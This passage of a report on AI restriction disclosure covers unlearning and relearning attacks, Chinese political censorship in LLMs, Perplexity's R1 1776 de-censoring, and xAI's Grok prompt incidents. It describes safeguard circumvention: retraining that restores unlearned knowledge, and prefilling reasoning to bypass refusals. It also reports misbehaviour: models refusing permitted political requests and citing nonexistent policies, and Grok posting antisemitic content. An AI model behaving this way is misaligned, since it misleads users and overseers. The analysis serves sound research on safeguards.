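Deeb and Roger also invented people with random birth years and confirmed that a model which had never seen them learned almost nothing about V from T (it reached 31.2% at best), so the recovered knowledge did not come from the retraining. They then taught a model the invented birthdays in a short extra round of training and made it unlearn them. This time, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, close to guessing, though RMU still failed. A developer could therefore get an impressive result by planting facts late in training and removing them again, but this would be little evidence that the same method removes knowledge from pretraining.

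In an essay on this work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger concluded that current techniques are much closer to refusal training than to removing information. A reader of the essay suggested that the test might be too strict, because a model stripped of everything about Harry Potter might recover the rest after a little retraining on part of it. That could happen with a story whose parts are closely connected, but it is unlikely with the dates of unrelated events. Removal that is so easily reversed would also be poor protection.

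Passing the test does not prove that the facts were removed, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might also pass. The test also requires separate facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

Later work supports the main finding. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) and Yoon and colleagues both review studies in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back, sometimes after routine processing that wasn't meant as an attack.

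### What else the model loses

Li and colleagues found that the model had lost introductory virology and computer security, though general biology and computer science had held up. The overall MMLU score fell only slightly because it averages dozens of subjects. They had collected harmless biology and security texts to use as retain sets, but they used Wikipedia instead because RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. Text too close to the forget set could teach the model the same material again. Li and colleagues didn't apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

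Jha and colleagues measured this kind of damage in a setting where they knew the exact target. They tried to stop models from reciting 50 songs or books, then counted the passages each model could still continue word for word. When the forget set consisted of the exact target passages, that count fell by an average of 99.4% across six models for the targeted works. It also fell by 86.3% for works they had not targeted.

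A real developer might have to build the forget set by searching the training data, which was worse in a different way. With the same unlearning method, using a forget set from one such search cut the requested passages by 21.4% and all the others by slightly more, 23.4%.

The side effects on general ability were hard to predict. On a reasoning test, Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.6 points after unlearning the exact passages, while Olmo-3-7B lost 0.1. A second unlearning method, run on three of the models, left average scores on six ability tests almost unchanged but suppressed 84.1% of the recitable passages from other works. A developer who reported only the ability tests could have claimed that nothing else had changed. RMU suppressed 67.5% of the requested passages and 66.1% of the other passages.

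Reciting lyrics is different from knowing how to grow a virus, and losing the other songs would matter to few people. But the spillover occurred even though the researchers could list every line they wanted removed, which nobody can do for weapons knowledge.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, found similar spillover with facts. Two common methods for unlearning a Wikipedia article damaged the model's knowledge of facts in related articles about as fast as its knowledge of facts that appeared only in the target article. They propose planning for removal before pretraining. Each source gets its own combination of extra neurons, which absorb what is specific to that source and which the developer can later switch off. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about six million Wikipedia articles, this nearly matched retraining without the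 article. A source can also be a group of texts, such as the Harry Potter books. But someone still has to decide which texts belong to the group, which could be hard for a dangerous skill because it may draw a little on each of thousands of ordinary papers.

### Knowledge that the model never learned

Filtering keeps hazardous material out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about risky biology. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The stricter version deleted every flagged document. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless, so it removed 4.96% of that stage's documents instead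 of 9.36%.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on WMDP biology questions that they had to answer without a list of options, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. This ignorance withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining withstood. One of those safeguards wore off quickly even when the further training used harmless Wikipedia text. A business that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore undo such a safeguard without intending to or finding out.

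A filtered model can still help if it gets the missing information from elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues put that information into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. The models were small by current standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some capabilities but warns of high costs, filtering errors and lower data quality. A developer has to choose the filter before an expensive training run and cannot easily correct it afterwards.

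Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering by combining it with unlearning. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and ran unlearning steps throughout pretraining. Restoring the missing medical knowledge to a 1-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone.

A list limited to what a developer removed after pretraining would omit knowledge filtered out of the pretraining data. A virologist using the model encounters the same gap either way, so a useful disclosure has to cover filtering too.

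### The argument over the word

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers expect things from unlearning that it cannot deliver. One of their examples is the 2024 international scientific report for the AI Seoul Summit, which suggested that unlearning could help remove abilities useful for making explosives and biological or chemical weapons. They accept that a developer can remove some intrinsically dangerous information, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, from the training data. But the formulas in their toxic-molecule example follow from high-school chemistry, which hardly anyone would want a model to lack.

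They also object that a user may already have a recipe and need only one harmless-looking detail about a reaction, so the model's knowledge alone does not determine whether its answer is dangerous. They advise policymakers to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts, and to stop hoping for a model that can do "everything but X". This advice makes disclosure more important, because outsiders cannot judge a developer's efforts without knowing what it did.

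Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "unlearning" for methods whose result matches a model retrained without the data. They object in particular to using it for the WMDP benchmark, which has no defined subset of the training data to delete and no retrained model for comparison. In their terms, a falling score on WMDP shows capability suppression.

Yoon and colleagues give a fair account of a practical objection to both papers. On this view, the risk is that a user gets the dangerous answer, so it is enough if the model reliably doesn't give it. They agree that this is often sufficient when the aim is to control the model's output. Bogen and colleagues likewise think that interested parties often care mainly about output, and Deeb and Roger say that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach.

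Whether to judge success by a model's output depends on who holds the weights, since only a developer that keeps them to itself can watch for failures and patch them. Even then, good output does not justify saying that knowledge was "removed". A developer that used RMU can say that the model fails most questions on the subject. One that filtered its training data can say which kinds of document it left out and how much further training the model went through without acquiring the missing knowledge. Deeb and Roger ask researchers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or to make it harder to access, and developers could easily do the same in their model cards.

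### How much to publish

A truthful entry about hazardous knowledge can still do harm if it is too detailed. A forget set is a reading list on the hazardous subject, assembled by experts. O'Brien and colleagues used the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set both to draw up their list of filter terms and to try to train the knowledge back in. The document that would best let an outsider check a removal would also help someone reverse it. Even for their proxy questions, Li and colleagues had two additional experts check each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the set under export rules.

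A vague entry is unlikely to be false, but it is useless because a statement like "We reduced hazardous biology knowledge" is true whether the model lost nearly all of that knowledge or only a little. Anthropic's remark about reducing the cyber skills of Opus 4.7 is vague in the same way.

Broad exclusions are easier to publish than narrow ones. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. That description is exact enough to check against a public database, but it doesn't single out any virus as especially useful to an attacker. A narrow exclusion reveals more about what would help an attacker, so a developer that keeps its exclusions narrow to preserve harmless knowledge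 can safely disclose less about what it removed.

Testing models on unpublished questions is a partial solution. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Before unlearning, and again after it, the models Zephyr and Yi scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones. A developer could publish its models' scores on such questions and show the questions only to an auditor.

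In an invented example, a company called Tern Labs has used unlearning on a model it runs on its own computers. The table shows one entry at three levels of detail, with invented figures.

| | Public model card | Business customer | Confidential auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the developer remove? | Access to advanced laboratory methods for altering dangerous viruses | As in the card, with losses nearby: introductory virology fell from 74% to 61%, and general biology did not change | The forget set of 9,200 papers, the retain set, and the reasons for choosing them |
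| By what means? | Unlearning after pretraining; the model fails most questions on the subject, but the knowledge may still be in its weights | As in the card, with a warning that customising the model may bring some knowledge back | The method and settings; a secret exam (72% before, 30% after); a retraining test (61%, against 70% for the original model) |
| On whose decision? | Tern's own, with no government request | As in the card | Minutes of the decision, including objections |
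| Who was told? | Readers of the card; users see no notice | Customers, 30 days before the change | A list of the laboratories that still have the original model |
| Who could check? | A named auditor, whose verdict appears in the card | The customer, who can run its own tasks on both versions for a month | The auditor, with both versions and the exam questions |

A vaccine company reading the middle column would know to test its virology work before the change or use another tool, but it would not learn which papers were in the forget set. Tern gives scores for whole subjects because a score for each laboratory technique would show roughly what the forget set covered.

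The auditor mainly checks the wording of the card. In the retraining test, the altered model regained 87% of the original's accuracy, so the auditor would strike out "removed" if Tern had written "removed the knowledge". Admitting that the knowledge may still be in the weights gives attackers little help, because published research already reports this about similar methods. The forget set is the dangerous part of the file, and a second copy could leak, so Tern might let the auditor read it only on Tern's premises.

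## Political topics suppressed in Chinese models, and the R1 1776 edit

Tern Labs chose what to remove from its model, but Chinese developers limit what their models say about politics because the state requires it. The state's rules are public, but the keywords and test questions developers use to apply them are not.

### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The Cyberspace Administration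 of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, registers services, audits models, and can fine companies or shut them down. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava.

Officials also question the models themselves. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was putting batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces part of the report. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that the tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

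A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set numerical requirements for these duties since November 2025. DeepSeek and the cloud division of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them violations of core socialist values. The others range from age discrimination to copyright infringement. Developers should keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly. They also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks, plus 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer.

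To pass, a model must give answers free of the 31 risks to at least 90% of a sample from the main question bank. It must also refuse at least 95% of the sampled must-refuse questions and no more than 5% of the sampled must-answer questions. The must-answer subjects include China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that refuses everything about Chinese politics should fail. Having to give an acceptable answer probably encourages official phrasing. However, CEIAS thinks companies most likely write the must-answer questions themselves. If so, a model could pass while refusing many harmless questions close to a sensitive subject.

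The standard also restricts pretraining data. Developers may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", and they must filter what they collect. Some of what a Chinese model doesn't say may therefore be missing from its weights. CSET, the American centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions in such a competitive industry.

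The standard requires providers to tell users about the service's suitable uses, its limitations, and the models and algorithms behind it. But its transparency rules don't require them to publish the keyword library, or to tell a user that a political rule has shaped an answer. So the public can learn who demanded the restriction and what it covers in general, but not which questions trigger it.

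### Refusal, official phrasing and omission

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times per model. The questions covered subjects such as protests mentioned in social media posts that Chinese censors had deleted, topics of blocked Wikipedia pages, and events in Human Rights Watch reports. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

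DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. Some answers from Chinese models disputed the question, including one that claimed no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main fact, such as an account of internet regulation that never mentioned the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A mistake like that could come from a lack of knowledge, and the American models made errors too, so only the higher error rate is evidence of censorship.

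Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether the Chinese models refused simply because they had learned from a censored internet. They refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused far less. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the Interim Measures, had the lowest refusal rate of the four. These results suggest that the rules are an important cause of the refusals, although the researchers caution that an observational study of nine models cannot prove it.

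*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which covers four Chinese models, found that 23% of political answers in Chinese deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A tester who counted only explicit refusals would record these deflections as compliance and miss a good deal of the suppression in Chinese.

Omission is harder to spot because the answer can look complete. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara looked for it in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They counted relevant keywords in the reasoning and in the answer for 99 frequently censored topics, and the reasoning contained significantly more in nearly all cases. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, which could explain part of the difference, but the answers also left out sensitive facts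 that appeared in the reasoning.

The US government has focused on how often Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's claims. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that Moonshot's later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, but hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI works for a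 government that competes with China over AI, but academic studies using other questions also found more suppression in Chinese.

The phrasing also appears in answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four newer models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and entities. When it asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, the answer began with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. For the ten most affected topics, the table shows how often material about China largely displaced material about the country in question.

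| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Questions about opposition parties or human rights caused many problems, whether or not the country was friendly to China, but few arose with food and geography. Qwen failed on 97.5% of questions about Taiwan, even though it looked the steadiest of the models. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

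CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used Claude to score the answers. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts, which may add their own system prompts. The table therefore shows what an OpenRouter customer might get, but it cannot show how much of the effect comes from the models' weights.

### Political avoidance in American models

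DeepSeek does not seem to refuse unusually often overall. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured refusal rates from July to September 2025 and found 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5, and 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese for DeepSeek. DeepSeek stood out for the topics it refused, which included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

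American models also refuse some political requests, including some about China. The best evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight models from American companies and two from DeepSeek. It asked them in English, from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about places that enforce laws against criticising authority, such as China and Thailand, and 14% about places that don't, such as Chile and Japan.

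Individual models vary widely around these averages. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material about any country, so developers can evidently build a model without this pattern.

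Some models also gave users unreliable explanations. They cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised the leaders of freer countries without mentioning it. The Board found no sign that the policy existed, and it could not determine whether the pattern came from training data, safety training or a deliberate choice.

Training data can have this effect. Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers found Chinese state media in a widely used training collection. They further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 6,400 news examples that followed state scripts. The resulting model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The researchers also asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o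 and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

The American models in Pan and Xu's study almost always answered questions about Chinese politics, while several in the Board's test refused to write campaign material. The evidence for a deliberate restriction is also much stronger in China, where the law requires one and officials test for it. Neither the Board nor the *Nature* study showed that an American company had acted on Beijing's wishes. A disclosure limited to deliberate changes would therefore miss most of what these two studies found. The Board wants companies to look for and report unintended copying of repressive laws, and to publish government requests and how they responded.

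### Reasons for the restrictions, and objections

Chinese law presents the restrictions as protecting national security, unity and social stability. The list of prohibited content also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which many other governments restrict. A company's immediate reason to comply is that it cannot lawfully launch a public service without passing the assessment.

A government can also argue that it is entitled to decide what people may publish on its territory. Social media companies partly accept this when they hide a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere.

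The Oversight Board objects that international human rights law strongly protects political speech and that laws against criticising authority violate that protection. On this view, a company that follows such a law takes part in the violation, even if it has little choice.

The rules' effects abroad are also hard to justify. Someone in Kenya who asks Kimi about Kenya's opposition parties has no connection with Chinese law, yet may receive an official Chinese statement. The damage may extend to nonpolitical work. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Saying that the code was for use in Tibet, or adding similar context, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. A business choosing a coding model would have no reason to test whether such context makes its code less secure.

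### Restrictions in the app and in the weights

The standard makes it difficult for a developer to limit the effects abroad by putting the restriction in a filter that only its Chinese customers use. Providers have to screen what users type, with keywords or classifiers, but the 90% pass mark applies to the text the model produces before any other processing. A developer therefore cannot reach it by filtering bad answers afterwards, and has to change the model itself or train a separate one for export.

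DeepSeek-R1's censorship is at least partly in its weights. *R1dacted* (2025) tested R1 outside DeepSeek's service, where the company's filters did not apply, and collected 10,030 prompts that triggered censorship. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, refused or gave censored answers to only about 13% of them. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of R1's censorship came from its own later training.

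Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to list every topic a model refuses to discuss, without knowing the topics in advance. They wrote the opening of the model's reasoning, with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and let the model continue. They kept up to ten entries from each list and dropped duplicates. They then had the model write six requests about each remaining entry and respond to them normally. If it refused at least half, they counted the topic as forbidden and used it to start another list.

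The checking step matters because a model may invent a list to fit the opening. Rager and colleagues tried the method on Tulu 3, whose developers had published its safety training data. It found 83% of the 36 topics that Tulu 3 had learned to refuse, only slightly more than the 77% found by simply asking the model. On a DeepSeek model, however, simply asking revealed none of the politically sensitive Chinese topics, while the new method found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests, the pandemic and censorship itself.

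That model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. The original Llama did not refuse these topics, so DeepSeek's training must have introduced the refusals. The method cannot show whether DeepSeek intended the refusals or the model picked them up from other training material. For example, they may have been among the R1 answers DeepSeek used for training, even if DeepSeek did not select any of those answers for their politics.

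The model still contained the knowledge. When the researchers started its reasoning with "I know that", it described the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, which it otherwise refused to discuss. This is suppression in the sense used earlier, and anyone who can edit the model's reasoning can get around it.

Rager and colleagues also found that the model's reasoning section was empty before 96% of the refusals they examined. An empty section is a useful warning sign of censorship but not proof, because it also preceded some short, harmless answers and some long answers that followed the official line. It also causes few refusals by itself. When the researchers forced an empty section on 100 harmless questions, the model refused three.

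Chinese testers have also begun to examine the reasoning. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a joint test by the research institute CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of R1's reasoning. The testers called this a new type of content security risk. If developers respond by training the reasoning to match the answer, outsiders will lose one of their best ways to spot omissions.

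Restrictions in the weights also reach other companies' products. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some models Japanese companies had built by retraining Chinese ones still gave politically approved answers. A company selling such a product may not know about the restriction, but its customers might ask about it. A US federal purchasing rule, discussed in a later section, includes a question to vendors about changes made for foreign governments.

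### R1 1776

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could try to undo the restriction. The American search company Perplexity did so within weeks and released the result, R1 1776, on 18 February 2025. One of its reasons was commercial, since a model that avoids discussing Taiwan is less useful for financial research, as Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* noted. When Perplexity's researchers asked R1 how Taiwanese independence might affect the chipmaker Nvidia's share price, it restated China's claim to the island and made no forecast. The edited model discussed export bans and cyberattacks, according to eWeek.

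Perplexity asked experts to identify about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. It then built a classifier that recognised these topics in several languages and used it to collect relevant user prompts, which numbered about 40,000 according to the software directory There's An AI For That. Perplexity paired the prompts with uncensored answers, including the reasoning behind them, and trained R1 on the pairs.

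Perplexity published the new weights under a licence that permits almost any use. The model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model as free of party censorship and its information as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". Perplexity tested this on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and human reviewers and AI judges checked whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. It also reported that the model did about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning tests. The card does not list the 300 topics, identify the experts or include any of the training answers.

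Rager and colleagues found refusals that Perplexity had missed. They tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which refused none of the sensitive Chinese topics in the standard format of 16 bits per weight but refused ten groups of them when compressed to 8 bits. Developers use this compression to save memory and computing power. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and responded that it could not answer.

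Rounding is a plausible explanation. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so compression moves each weight to the nearest one. Suppose these values are 0.01 apart and Perplexity's training lowered one weight from 0.503 to 0.498. Both numbers round to 0.50, so compression cancels the change. If this happens to enough weights, the old behaviour can return. If this explanation is right, Perplexity had mostly suppressed DeepSeek's restriction, and what was needed to restore it remained in the weights.

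Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals when they connected directly to Perplexity's service, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running the compressed version of the model. The company had evaluated the uncompressed version, so its published test may have been sound for that version but did not cover the one customers were using. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April, seven weeks after the release.

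### Whether undoing a restriction needs the same disclosure

Developers who lift a restriction should arguably have to disclose less than those who add one, because their users lose nothing they had before and may regain access to facts that a government wanted to hide. A short notice might have been enough if Perplexity had only restored an earlier version of R1.

But Perplexity had no earlier version without the restriction, so it had to teach the model new answers that somebody had chosen. That choice matters little for the date of the Tiananmen Square protests but much more for the status of Taiwan, on which governments disagree. An answer that Perplexity considers neutral may look partisan in Beijing or Taipei. Unless readers can see the training answers, they can't tell whether the company removed a viewpoint or replaced it with another.

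The edit may also have affected unrelated refusals. In tests by Rager and colleagues, the DeepSeek model refused requests about drug use and academic cheating, while Perplexity's model answered them. The original Llama also answered them, so losing these refusals may matter little, and a few differences between two automated searches could be due to chance. But the model card reports tests only of censorship, mathematics and reasoning, and a school choosing between the models would also want to know whether other refusals changed.

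The same five questions therefore fit both edits, although the answers are quite different.

| | DeepSeek's restriction | Perplexity's edit |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer remove? | Independent or critical answers on sensitive political topics | Refusals and official phrasing on about 300 topics |
| By what means? | Training that left at least some of the knowledge in the weights | Further training on new answers |
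| On whose decision? | The developer's, under state rules | Perplexity's own |
| Who was told? | Anyone who reads the rules; the standard requires no notice with the answer | Readers of the model card and launch announcement |
| Who could check? | Anyone with the weights, but without an unrestricted R1 for comparison | Anyone, by comparing R1 1776 with DeepSeek's R1 |

Perplexity does better in the last row than almost any developer discussed so far, because outsiders can download the models from before and after the edit. Anthropic's customers did not have both versions of Opus 4.7 or Fable 5.2.

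Perplexity could also have published far more than Tern Labs without much risk, because a list of topics that China censors is unlikely to hurt anyone. It could have released the 300 topics and the training answers, leaving out any prompts that might identify its users. Readers could then have judged whether the model was "unbiased". If Perplexity had also listed the formats it tested, its customers could have seen that the compressed version was not among them.

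## Grok and the publication of system prompts

Elon Musk's company xAI has published some of the text that shapes its model's political answers. In May 2025, after two embarrassing edits, it began posting the system prompts of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X and in its own apps. System prompts suit this kind of disclosure because they are plain text, so readers can understand the exact instructions without technical training. But the instructions that xAI blamed for its worst incident were missing from the published prompts, and by September 2026 the company had not updated those prompts for almost ten months.

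### The edits of February and May 2025

In February 2025, X users spotted a new line in Grok's instructions: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI did not yet publish its prompts, but it let Grok recite them on request. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

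On 14 May, Grok began bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement that IT-Online reproduced, xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt for the Grok bot on X without authorisation, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks on employees' edits and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised to publish its prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

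xAI put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, which keeps earlier versions of a file, so anyone can compare two versions line by line. One of the first prompts xAI posted described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to PolitiFact, xAI added two instructions to the published prompt over the weekend, telling Grok to treat opinions found in the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. xAI also wrote that Grok did not need to repeat the point about the media to users. Readers of the prompt noticed the change, which someone chatting with Grok probably would not have. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s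 Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were making that accusation by Tuesday morning.

That same Tuesday, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, and it stopped Grok's public replies that evening.

Willison at first guessed that the published lines were the cause, but on 12 July xAI gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company blamed an update to code that feeds into the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was active for 16 hours, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. xAI said it had run ablations, which remove one part at a time to see what changes, and had traced the posts to three lines. One included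 the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so in a thread full of hate speech it tended to join in.

Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts, which means people who studied them that week were reading an incomplete text. xAI called the faulty code deprecated (out of date), so the lines may have been left over from before it began publishing its prompts. Outsiders still can't tell how much the published instructions contributed, because only xAI could rerun its experiments on the bot as it was that day.

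xAI was uploading its prompts by hand. In Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he called this inadequate and proposed that GitHub receive each new prompt automatically when it goes live. That would prevent accidental gaps, but only for the parts of the product that xAI connected. 404 Media later found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for a range of personas, including a "crazy conspiracist". A list of what xAI had published by November, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), includes no persona prompts.

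### One instruction, before and after

Musk replaced the model behind Grok with Grok 4 on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, because it has none, and came back with the MechaHitler joke. On 15 July, xAI added an instruction for questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, and later extended it:

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Before | "Avoid searching on X or web in these cases." |
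| After | "Avoid searching on X or web in these cases, even when asked." |

The three added words suggest that Grok had still been searching when users told it to, and that xAI decided to override those users. If a journalist asked Grok to look up what people were posting about it and it answered from memory, she would probably assume it had malfunctioned, but she could find the real reason in the published prompt. xAI had also announced the problem publicly, so for this small restriction outsiders knew what had changed, how and why.

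By November, xAI was also publishing text that it placed before conversations for businesses connecting directly to its models. There is little sign that publishing prompts has helped people get around them, though it could. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reports that with the safety policy in the prompt, the model answered at most 1% of harmful requests in chat, even when testers used known tricks. When it could act through software tools, it complied with 8 to 10% of harmful tasks. xAI did not say whether the testers had exploited the published wording, and it later admitted that an error had limited its earlier chat tests to English.

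### Behaviour with no matching instruction

Grok 4 also sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question, and users could see these searches. Yet The Decoder pointed out that the published prompt did not tell Grok to consider Musk's opinions. Willison guessed that Grok searched for them because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI largely confirmed this, saying that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none and looked for the company's or Musk's views instead. The company then added a line to the prompt requiring responses to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

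Nobody could have predicted this habit by reading the prompt, because it came from how the trained model reasoned. People discovered it only because Grok displayed its searches.

Publishing the system prompt also would not reveal a deliberate change to the weights. If xAI wanted Grok to stop describing Musk as a source of misinformation, it could train the model on a few thousand answers that leave him out. The published prompt would not change, and Grok could recite it accurately without revealing the training. People discovered the February edit because it was written as an instruction in the prompt.

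The effect of an instruction also depends on the model's weights. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, argued that a small change to the system prompt would not have made other companies' models racist. On this view, the lines xAI blamed mattered only because its training had left the model so easily swayed. xAI's model cards describe that training in a few general sentences. The September card mentions safeguards to improve "political objectivity" but does not explain what they were.

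### Measuring the political shift

The best public comparison of Grok's political answers over time comes from the New York Times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They connected directly to Grok and placed xAI's old system prompts before the questions to approximate earlier versions of the chatbot. According to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, especially on government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

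The reporters could do this because they had the old prompts, which is a strong argument for publishing them. But replaying old prompts measures what the prompts do, so it can miss changes in training, and it leaves out any instruction that xAI never published. To separate the effects of prompts and training, a tester would run both the old and the new model with both the old and the new prompt. If the answers change when only the model changes, the cause is in the weights. Testers can do this only while the company keeps the old model available.

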